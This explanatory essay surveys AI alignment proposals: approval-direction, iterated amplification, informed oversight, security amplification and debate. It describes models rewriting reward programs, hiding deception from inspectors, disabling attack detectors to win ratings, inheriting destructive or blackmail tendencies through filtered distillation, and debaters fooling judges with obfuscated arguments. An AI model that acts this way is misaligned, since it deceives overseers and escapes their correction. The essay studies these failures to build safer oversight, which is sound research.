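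Suppose a cleaning robot has a program that scores the state of the floor. An ordinary RL agent predicts what score it will receive, so it may rewrite the program to give a dirty floor full marks. An observation-utility agent uses its current program to score the future it predicts after the rewrite. The floor is still dirty in that future, so the rewrite scores badly. This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

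The hard problem arises when the scoring program has to measure how much a person likes the plan, because the robot may be able to change what the person likes. An approval-directed agent avoids this by replacing the scoring program with the person's present judgement, as in Byrnes's brainwashing example.

A commenter on an earlier post in the series objected that RL doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, since it only strengthens whatever thinking led to reward during training. Demski agreed that RL agents don't have to seek control of their reward to count as RL agents. But he worries that the feedback can't count against an agent that does seek it, because an accurate model of where the rewards come from will predict them at least as well as any other model.

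Something similar can go wrong when a system learns what people want from labelled examples. In Demski's example, a system being taught to build bridges might learn that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labelled as building a bridge". This fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning, and more labels of the same kind can't rule it out. Similarly, a model of Hugh's approval could learn to predict what gets typed into the ratings file, which is how the thief got in. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify examples from imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. But people would then need understandable explanations of the system's learned models, and he considers this a large problem in its own right.

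He leaves open how far to trust the learned model of human evaluation. He also leaves open how an agent that seeks approval for each action can compete with one that plans ahead.

### Judging ideas that nobody understands yet

Byrnes restated both difficulties in 2026. He worries that the agent's learned substitute for the overseer may disagree with the real person. Hugh's occasional ratings can correct the substitute, but Byrnes points out that even one plan may be hard or impossible for a person to inspect, because the plan exists only in terms of the AI's own model of the world.

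Byrnes also argues that the substitute can't judge ideas the person doesn't understand. Someone rating results can see that a new battery works without following the chemistry, but they would have to understand an idea to rate it in advance. Byrnes imagines an agent that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of today's supervisor wouldn't understand it.

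Hugh might approve a cheap experiment without understanding the theory behind it, and Christiano would also give him time, assistants and explanations. This works as long as someone can turn the new idea into steps Hugh can judge. Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's methods for building stronger overseers would work very well.

Byrnes still thinks approval-direction may have some promise, because people sometimes seem to be approval-directed. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest, partly because he admires someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes also calls Hugh. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Although the trick might please the real Hugh later, it appals the Hugh whom Alex imagines while deciding what to do. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant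 for people to think that those they admire would approve of them. If human brains can work like this, he argues, approval-direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence. He admits that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives were stronger.

Wei Dai doubts that the human example shows the problem can be solved. He asks whether the most brilliant people tend to go into mathematics because others can check a proof more easily than a philosophical argument or a long-term strategy. If so, the need for approval holds people back in fields where good work is hard to judge. He also suspects that people are safe partly because their intelligence is limited. Developers could build the same limit into an AI, but someone else could copy the design and remove it.

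Dai adds that philosophers and strategists mainly seek the approval of living people, not imagined ones. If imagined approval drifts from what is good, he sees no feedback that would correct it. Byrnes replies that he isn't proposing an alignment plan. He wants to study how the brain gets people to act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, and for that he only needs some people to do so some of the time.

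That answers the claim about what most people do, but not the claim about feedback. Alex's beliefs about Hugh guide him, and Byrnes himself notes that the real Hugh may not care about honesty at all.

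## Iterated amplification trained by imitation

Christiano proposes strengthening the supervisor every time the AI system improves, so that the supervisor can judge ideas that today's supervisor couldn't. In ALBA, an early version of this proposal, a person trains a system that is no more capable than they are, then uses copies of it as assistants to help train a more capable system. Copies of that system become the next assistants, and the process repeats. The person and the assistants could train each new system by rating what it does, but in the simplest version the system imitates them.

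### A person with a model to consult

Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person answering questions with access to a model $M$. Imitative amplification trains $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, then does the same again with the improved $M$. If $M_0$ imitates an unaided person, each round aims for

$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n).$$

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask one copy of the model which design costs more, another which routes each design serves badly, and another what could go wrong. The person then weighs the answers and picks a design. Training teaches the model to make the same choice directly, so in the next round its copies can help with harder questions.

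The goal appears only in how the person divides the question and weighs the answers, so the model has no outside score to exploit. But if the person and the copies go wrong together, nothing else corrects them.

The help can be inefficient, because even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their incentives or rivalries as in a human team. Hubinger notes that $M$ can also answer some of the questions in the person's place, for instance when it is confident.

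### The induction

The safety argument is a proof by induction, and it needs three premises:

- $M_0$ is aligned.
- If $M_n$ is aligned, then so is $\mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$, the person with copies of $M_n$ to consult.
- If $\mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$ is aligned, then so is the model that learns to imitate it.

If all three hold, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. The overseer also stays more capable than the model being trained, because a person with many copies of a model should be able to do more than one copy can alone.

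One critic of ALBA liked it as a practical method but doubted that it makes sense to speak of an agent staying aligned as its capacity grows. Christiano thought "aligned" has a plausible definition at each level of capacity, but he agreed that the question was reasonable and that his whole approach might well fail on this point.

The premise about training has a more practical difficulty, because each new model will get questions unlike those it learned from. A defender of amplification pointed out that a model which behaves well in training but badly on some unusual input must be able to distinguish that input from the training inputs. Developers can often produce such inputs themselves and train the model on them. The dangerous inputs are those that a model can easily recognise but nobody can easily produce. His example is a model that kills everyone if it receives an edict signed by the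 pope. Developers can't forge the signature, so they would have to find the part of the model that checks it and see what the model does if the check passes.

### A million people in one model

If the person consults ten copies of the model on every question, $M_1$ does the work of 11 people, $M_2$ the work of 111, and $M_6$ the work of 1,111,111, a million of whom are in the bottom row of the tree. If each of them spent an hour on their part, the total would be about 127 years of uninterrupted work, but $M_6$ has to give the answer in a single pass.

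Training never requires running the full tree, so it takes far less work. If each round needs 10,000 worked answers, six rounds take 60,000 answers from people and 600,000 calls to the model. Running the full tree on 10,000 questions would take about 11 billion human answers.

However, the tree grows tenfold every round and the model doesn't. If developers made the model ten times larger each round to keep up, $M_6$ would be a million times the size of $M_0$ and they would have saved very little computation. A model of roughly constant size can keep up only if it finds shortcuts, which some tasks allow. For example, a million people could add up the numbers from one to a million, but a model can learn the formula. If the million people are each trying a different key in a lock, there may be no shortcut to learn.

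Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to use shortcuts, and say that its method will generally not mirror the tree. But a finite model can't have a shortcut for everything an ever-growing tree can do, so the tree's capacity must eventually exceed the model's. Then the model, like the block-stacking robot, may copy the wrong part of the demonstration. For example, it might reproduce the firm conclusion of a long analysis but lack the capacity to do the analysis.

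### When the steps are harder than the answer

Christiano's condition for avoiding this is that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. Wei Dai offers a case where it seems to be much harder, in which the task is to predict some property of a molecule. An ordinary model could learn to do this from measurements, without representing any physics. If the overseer knows quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks will be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn than the property. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks will be to invent it.

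Christiano replies that amplification only has to find some structure that lets the model make the prediction, so the person doesn't have to do quantum mechanics. The full tree would solve the problem easily, but once training steps come between the layers, many branches get stuck because the model can't learn to handle them. What remains may be an opaque rule that happens to predict well, and developers then need a separate argument that the rule is safe.

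Dai asks why the person shouldn't just train a separate model on the measurements and consult it in the next round. Christiano thinks the method could end up like that, though he expects there are more natural ways to combine the two. Either way, amplification probably has to be able to reproduce or check most of what the opaque model does, because otherwise the overseer can't know what the model has learned. This loses much of the saving. The measurements show that the predictions are accurate, but the induction doesn't cover a component that learned from measurements instead of from an aligned overseer.

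### Small errors over many rounds

The induction treats each step as either preserving alignment or not. In practice, training will probably preserve it with some chance of failure. If each round keeps the good behaviour of the previous one with a probability of 99%, the chance that it survives 50 rounds is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

This is optimistic, since it counts only one chance to fail per round. Suppose instead that an answer is right only if all ten of the answers it depends on are right, and that each use of a model adds its own 1% chance of error. Then $M_0$ is right 99% of the time, $M_1$ about 90% ($0.99^{11}$), $M_2$ about 33% ($0.99^{111}$), and $M_3$ about once in 70,000 attempts.

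The person could ask three copies each question and go with the majority. If the copies fail independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 0.03%. This triples the number of calls, from 10 to 30 a question, and the bottom row of the six-round tree grows from a million to 729 million.

Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently. If a question misleads one of them because of something they all learned, it will mislead the other two. The failure rate stays at 1% if all failures are shared in this way, and even if only a tenth are, it falls only to about 0.12%, four times the rate with independent copies. A hidden planner would be worse, since its copies could all choose to fail on the same question.

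Checking an answer can work better than voting on it. If a copy proposes a route across a city, the person can check that each street joins the next. This catches a mistake even if every copy makes it, but only in tasks where answers are easier to check than to find.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether iterated amplification could learn anything without being given correct answers. They used five small problems about shuffles, lists and networks. A hand-written program took the person's place, splitting each question into simpler ones and combining the answers.

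| Task | Typical question | How the program splits it | Uses of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeating a shuffle of 64 items many times? | Find where half the repeats take it, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
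| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add one | 24,000 |

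The model began by answering at random. The program could answer the simplest questions with almost no help, by looking up facts, so the model learned those first. The model's answers then helped the program with slightly harder questions. To use the program less, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. This second model then produced most of the training examples.

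The amplified model solved the same tasks as a model trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. This is a good result because amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers, so it would have been useful even if it had been much slower.

The researchers also measured how errors accumulate. On the shuffling task, the model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, which in turn was a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below. These losses stayed small, but the hardest shuffling questions were only about five levels deep, and for some tasks the program included checks. In the shortest-path task, for example, it tested whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and it could report that the answers it received were inconsistent.

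The experiment used a program in place of a person, so it doesn't show whether people can split up realistic problems. The training questions also have to include every subquestion that comes up. In this experiment the researchers could choose suitable questions from the start, but for realistic tasks the designer would have to work out which ones to include.

The experiment couldn't show much about the capacity gap either. The comparison model learned all five tasks from correct answers, so a model of that size could do them. The experiment also tested only whether answers were correct. The induction requires the model to be aligned as well, and a model can get the distance between two points wrong without being misaligned.

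### Can a group understand what its members don't?

Yudkowsky doubts that amplification preserves alignment even if every copy is perfect. He made this objection in a written exchange with Christiano, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018). Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, and he would then have no way to make it order the food he likes.

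Yudkowsky thinks alignment works in a similar way. People can apply their good intentions only to things they understand. If kind people operate the parts of a computer and none of them knows what the program does, their kindness doesn't make the program aligned. Letting them depart from the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell when they should.

Yudkowsky's example is Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. If each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, he doesn't see how any number of them could invent the technique without mechanically running a program that understands more than they do. The workers get only a day each because people who worked for a month at a time couldn't produce enough training examples.

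Christiano replies that he thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever earns a high rating. He plans to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that optimisation, and repeat. He doesn't claim that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned, and he accepts that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the method would have failed.

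This replaces a general claim about groups with a narrower one about how they work, but someone still has to recognise a harmful search. If the search is spread over a million messages, the people sending them may all be unable to notice it. Christiano hopes that a stronger overseer with insight into the model can detect such a search, and he says he would largely give up on the approach if informed oversight proved impossible.

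The two also disagree about whether most intellectual work can be divided into parts that people understand. Christiano expects that people who each work for only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers, and he proposed experiments to settle this. The 2018 tasks don't settle it, because the programmers understood the whole method before they wrote the program that splits it up.

Yudkowsky adds that even if an imperfect copy of a good person is still good, each later round produces an imperfect copy of a group of earlier imperfect copies, and that has to be good too.

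### Would it be safe and competitive?

Hubinger separates outer alignment (whether the training target is good) from inner alignment (whether the trained model really pursues that target). The target here is the endless tree of people consulting people that the loop would approach with perfect training. Because the tree contains only people, whom developers can choose and instruct, he hopes that all the planning in it will come from human judgement. He mentions the alternative that ideas might spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. He also accepts that the people might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

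For inner alignment, he also has $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ inspect $M$ for deception whenever the training target changes, using tools that reveal something of how the model works internally. The inspections have to be frequent because a model that has already become deceptive might start hiding the evidence. Verifying that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses outputs by how well they match the target and not by their consequences, might be easier than checking for deception. A model that chose outputs by their consequences might give vague answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict.

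The inspector is always at least as strong as anything the model has had to imitate. But the model may become stronger than its targets if it finds a much more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks it has to find one for training to be practical. Making the method practical can therefore reduce the inspector's advantage over the model. Even a stronger inspector could miss deception if deception is easier to hide than to find.

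He cautiously expects imitating human language, with some data-saving techniques, to be competitive for tasks that mostly need thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The project could still stall if training never produces a model transparent enough to pass inspection. The finished system must also be good enough, which depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, imitating the tree won't solve them.

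### What the student learns besides the answers

Researchers have since found that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up habits that nobody can see in those outputs. This matters for the premise that distillation preserves alignment, because an overseer might read every training example, find nothing wrong, and still get a model with an unwanted habit.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment behind subliminal learning, an effect researchers described in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

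The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activity. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student learning to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift and so favours cats too. When the researchers reversed this shift in the student, it lost more than half of the learned preference. In a different model the same shift can represent something else, so the preference transfers less reliably.

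Iterated amplification would be exposed to this, because each round starts from the previous model and uses copies of that model to help write the training examples. This could help the developers if the model has good habits, but it could also pass a bad habit from round to round without any trace in the answers.

The numbers experiment is fragile, though. Both groups used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and both found that the preference didn't transfer when they trained all the weights. The 2025 researchers also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them. The wording around the questions also matters. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same standing instructions as in training. With no standing instructions, it did so in 13%, compared with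 9% before any training.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more harmful trait than a preference for wolves, a tendency to delete things. They trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks such as listing directories, and removed every example that mentioned deletion or anything like it. On tasks where deleting was possible but unnecessary, students trained on the remaining examples chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a version where the agents could investigate and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the students' attempts destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

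The size of this effect is uncertain, because three students that differed only in their training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Training on any teacher's short plans also made students somewhat more destructive when they had no chance to investigate first, so the 35.5% isn't all due to the teacher's bias. The filter may also have left a pattern in the data, because it was so strict that it kept only 64 of 400 examples in one run. Still, students became more destructive even when the teacher was a different size, so sharing a starting model can't be the whole explanation.

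Filtering by meaning seems to work no better. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes teachers that reword ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Some sentences even criticize what the teacher likes, as when a teacher that loves dolphins rewords a sentence calling them vicious bullies. Checking the content still did not stop the preference from spreading.

The most realistic evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The researchers trained an untuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from various teachers. Training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro taught it to doubt that the year was really 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived test, while training on unrelated models' answers to the same prompts largely did not. The researchers count the transfer from Pro as evidence against subliminal learning,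 because the two Gemini models don't share a starting point. Instead, a milder form of the behaviour may remain in the data after filtering, or the student may infer what sort of assistant would write such answers.

The answers that mattered most for doubts about the date were those to the 7% of prompts where one of the teachers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were those to the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Removing these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed the behaviour. An overseer who finds a bad habit may therefore do better to replace the old answers than to delete them. Google DeepMind could take the replacements from an unrelated model, but in iterated amplification the person writes them with help from copies of the model that has the habit.

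## Iterated amplification trained by approval

Iterated amplification can use approval instead of imitation. The person and their AI assistants rate the answers that the next model proposes, rather than writing an answer for it to copy, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano usually means this version when he describes the method. By 2019 Ought, a research organisation that worked on splitting hard questions into smaller ones, had also moved from splitting up the work of answering to splitting up the work of evaluating answers.

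### Why use ratings?

Wei Dai asked why the training had changed from imitation to RL. Developers usually choose RL because nobody can demonstrate the task, because ratings take less effort than demonstrations, or because they want the system to outperform its demonstrators. None of these reasons seemed to apply, since the amplified overseer can already do the task as well as the next model is supposed to. He found an answer in the gap between model and overseer capacity that *Against mimicry* describes. A model that can't match an increasingly capable overseer may, like the block-stacking robot, copy the wrong part of the overseer's behavior.

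Suppose the overseer gives that robot 1 for a fast stack, 0.9 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse. A robot that always knocks the pile over averages 0, and one that always stacks slowly averages 0.9. A robot that stacks slowly but fails 5% of the time averages 0.855. The Wasserstein distance favoured this last robot because its failures matched the demonstrator's, but here the overseer rates only the outcome.

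Dai had suggested keeping imitation and having the overseer simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning, then lower it and try to improve the model in some other way. This suggestion, which got no reply, is close to "meeting halfway".

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) describes the training step, which uses the simplest RL rule with the amplified overseer's rating of each answer as the reward. The researcher Rohin Shah asked why this needs RL, since only the immediate rating counts. Christiano replied that a model writes its answer one word at a time, so the training algorithm still has to determine which words contributed to the rating.

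Saunders was puzzled about how ratings could keep improving from round to round, because a better player of an Atari game isn't automatically a better judge of moves. He proposes that judging a move involves answering smaller questions, such as which facts about its consequences would be most useful to know. A model can also be trained by approval to answer these questions, and better answers lead to better ratings.

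All this assumes that answers are easier to judge than to produce. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the same assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposes using trained agents to help the user evaluate the next agent. They point out that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as finding the answer. They expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. In their proposal, however, users rate outcomes instead of approving actions in advance.

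Ratings from an amplified overseer also take a lot of computation. If one rating takes ten times as much computation as one action, Christiano says, developers have to rate fewer than one action in ten. Dai argues that an agent that predicts such an elaborate overseer may still lose to an agent with a simple reward, because it has to spend much of its capacity on the prediction and so can consider fewer plans.

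### Training as a search for mistakes

Dai's main objection was that, with enough training, a model will find any flaw in the evaluation. If some bad answer earns a very high rating, the model will eventually produce it, and training will then make that answer more probable. An overseer who writes demonstrations passes on such an answer only if they come up with it themselves.

A model can mislead its overseer without intending to. In a discussion with Hubinger, Dai described a model whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training rewarded the model for thinking this way, and an inspector who looks for a plan to fool the overseer won't find one. Hubinger expected training to change models slowly enough for the overseer to notice the problem as it developed. Dai doubted that future training methods would always be slow. He also noted that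 in the early rounds, when the overseer is still weak, even a moderately powerful training process could exploit flaws in its judgement.

Leike and colleagues say reward gaming may be the greatest weakness of their approach, though they cite successes in games and simulated control tasks. Dai suspected that these systems behaved well only because nobody had optimised them very hard.

An overseer who writes demonstrations may also search through many options, but Dai thought this was safer than the search that training performs. The overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which kinds to avoid because they might trigger a mistake. Training runs the same crude search in every situation, within limits the designers had to choose beforehand.

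Christiano suggested penalising the model for straying from an imitator, or using "meeting halfway". He thought both remedies might help but would be tricky. His bigger concern was that the overseer has to be secure anyway. Searching many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to make decisions, and a finished system that can't do it will lose to systems that can. Amplification also magnifies whatever searching the people in it do.

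This is a good reason to make the overseer secure, but it doesn't refute Dai's comparison. A system that sometimes needs a large search could still use a small one when that is enough, while RL searches throughout training.

Saunders hoped that the overseer could examine each new candidate more thoroughly as the number of candidates grew. This works if the overseer can reject each bad answer with some finite amount of computing. The overseer could also reject many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. He said both ideas still had to be worked out.

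### Making the overseer harder to fool

A majority vote among copies of an overseer reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with an argument that misleads every copy. Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for the problem of building a group that is harder to fool than its members. He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, and he wants every round to multiply that difficulty.

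He suggests letting no member of the group see the whole input. Suppose reading the phrase "not playing solitaire" would make a person go badly wrong. One copy could look at a single word and answer questions about it. Another might see only that some person lacks some property, and have to ask other copies what the property is. The group could then work out what the sentence meant without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would have to get a copy to produce the phrase, even though the copies choose their wording partly at random.

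Christiano gives a more formal argument in *Universality and security amplification*. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that a person asked to make up a question at random would come up with $Q$, and define the question's complexity as

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q).$$

Suppose the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the simplest questions that nobody can split further. The group can then split any complex question until every piece is too simple to be an attack, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

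Splitting a question makes it simpler only if the pieces don't reveal where they came from. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu, or many other things. In Christiano's calculation, if a question is split into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

The argument also needs the simple questions to be safe. Ten people who each made up a question every 30 seconds could test about 2 million a year, and Christiano thinks developers could test 100 million ($10^8$). He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of that size to contain no attack and unsafe relying on a set of $10^{30}$, and he isn't sure about sizes in between.

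He acknowledges that his definition of complexity can't be the right one, and that the method removes only the flaws that came from people, so flaws introduced by training would remain. He later added that splitting up inputs in this way clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

The group also loses abilities. Dai describes a translator who has learned French from many examples and can't explain their feel for it. If nobody may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes the group can learn to use outside experts. He considers it an open question whether such a limited overseer could still become arbitrarily intelligent by working in large enough groups.

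Christiano's approach relies on people knowing how to be helpful while leaving the user in control, and this knowledge might be lost in the same way as French. Dai doubted that a model could learn it in small pieces. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest Christiano held for criticisms of his approach, awarded $5,000 for Dai's points and another $3,000 to Eric Langlois for a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks. Another criticism is that copies who each see very little of a malicious input may not recognise it, even if it would be obvious to someone who saw all of it.

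Well-meaning members can also do harm together by accident. In Christiano's example, one copy asks what the user wants and another asks which behaviour would best achieve it. Both questions seem innocent, but together they make the group pursue a fixed goal. To prevent this, people would need to know which combinations of steps are dangerous, and Christiano thinks that requires theoretical progress as well as common sense.

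### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer that can't be fooled by strange inputs may still lack information that the model has. Christiano defines informed oversight as being able to figure out all the information the model has about how good a proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* requires the overseer's rating to be an efficient estimate of the action's value relative to the agent, so the agent can't use its information to predict the overseer's errors. This condition failed when Arthur saw a crack in the bridge that Hugh didn't see.

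The overseer can be much smarter than the agent and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose the overseer asks for an original picture and the agent copies an obscure one. The agent knows which picture it copied, but the overseer might have to look through every picture ever made to find it. When Dai asked for an example with higher stakes, Christiano described an AI that defends a computer network. If the AI gets a high rating whenever there seems to have been no attack, it can earn one by disabling whatever would have detected the attack.

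Dai suggested that the agent explain its actions and that the overseer give a low rating to any action it still doesn't understand. The overseer could learn to understand more actions in later rounds. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer that rejects them all wastes much of what the agent has learned. By the time amplification has made the overseer clever enough to understand one such action, the agent will have found harder ones. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design because of an incomprehensible argument about physics. If people always refuse such advice, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

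The overseer cannot rely on approving actions that have worked before, because the network AI that disables the alarms also has a perfect record as far as the overseer can tell. The overseer also cannot approve only actions it understands, because every action has some consequences that nobody understands.

Dai objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try many ways to protect a network, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he agreed that judging by past results is too useful to give up. So rating actions in advance protects people less than it seems to, because errors in the overseer's earlier observations can carry over into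 its forecasts.

Dai also proposed giving the overseer access to the agent's training data, which Christiano thought was one reason to hope for a solution. But the agent may have learned things from the data that the overseer would miss when studying it, and nobody knows how to guarantee that the overseer would find them all.

Another idea is to reward the agent both for taking good actions and for explaining what it did. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers actions that would get a lower rating if the agent explained them well. Unless the bonus for explaining makes up for the lower rating, the agent gets more reward by leaving out the fact that would cause it.

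In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders also proposes to make up for very unreliable checks by raising the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If a check catches one plagiarised picture in 1,000 and plagiarism would otherwise earn the agent 1 point, a penalty of more than 1,000 points makes plagiarism lose points on average. The overseer doesn't have to catch every forbidden action, but its check must have some chance of catching each one. The agent would also have to learn from enormous penalties that almost never occur, much like the trading program that received an occasional correction of −500.

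### Is imitation safer?

Hubinger thinks there is a better case that imitation is safe, because its training target is the endless tree of people consulting people. With approval, the tree also contains models, each searching for the answer that the people and models below it would rate highest, so the tree isn't safe if people can be fooled. The overseer could write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to it, but Hubinger suspects that seeing the model's answer would still influence the rating.

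Saunders thinks the difference is smaller, because the people in the tree may run dangerous searches too. One of them could search all possible answers for the one with the highest rating. In his 2019 post, he argued that with unlimited computing both versions would give that answer. Dai and Shah objected that the procedure he called imitation was really a kind of RL, and that if an overseer considers only a few options, an accurate imitator should do the same. Saunders answered that the people could still run the larger search unless someone forbade it, and that it might be hard to forbid without making the system much less capable.

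Hubinger would tell the people not to do such things. Saunders replied that developers can restrict approval too, for instance with automatic checks that discard any answer outside a class known to be safe. They could also limit an AI to sentences that people wrote in advance, or to direct quotations from human writing. If imitation needs restrictions to be safe, it should be compared with restricted approval.

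Hubinger said that if the restrictions make the tree less capable, that is a competitiveness problem, not an alignment problem. But Dai pointed out that the people in the tree could make it safe by agreeing to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling the tree aligned means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger thought this was a good point and restated his view as a prediction that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

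Saunders and Hubinger disagree less than they first appear to. Saunders agrees that imitation is probably safer for problems that people can split up without a large search, and he would use approval only when necessary. He expects it to be necessary often, for instance when a system has to find better ways of splitting up problems than people know. Hubinger has suggested training a model by imitation first and then using it to judge other models. Neither has evidence that would settle how much useful work a system can do without a large search.

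### Making approval affordable through debate

In debate, one AI gives an answer and another looks for faults in it, so that the judge has to settle only a small part of the dispute. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program and a second AI that says one function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, and a person can quickly check that. In the tree of 1,111,111 people from the previous section, a debate would follow a single branch through seven questions.

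*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theorem from the 2018 proposal. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes an extremely long time. But the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real honest debater might be right and still lack the computing power to produce the argument that proves it.

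A dishonest debater can take advantage of this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose two debaters know from a quick test that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but neither can find its two prime factors. The dishonest one says it is prime and splits this into ten claims. The first is that no factor lies in the first tenth of the range where the smaller factor must be, the second that none lies in the next tenth, and so on. One claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they pick one at random in each of six rounds, they have a one-in-a-million chance of following the false claim to the end. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments, known as obfuscated arguments, arose naturally in experiments with debate.

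In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid the problem by not splitting questions in this way. They prove that an honest debater can win with little more computation than solving the task alone would take. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. If an AI drafts a contract, for example, a person might read the same small number of sentences whether it runs to ten pages or a thousand. They also prove a version for partly random human judgements, which they formalise in the proof-checking program Lean.

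But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. The AI that changed the program would need to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The method saves the judge time, but it works only where someone can write such an argument at a reasonable length.

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting questions, but it gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't tell which probability to challenge. Her argument fails because these probabilities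 don't establish that all ten claims are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this method:

- An honest Alice can beat any dishonest Bob if she can divide the problem into parts that she can solve and the division is *stable*.
- An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her division is unstable and her argument is obfuscated. He needs not much more computation than she does.

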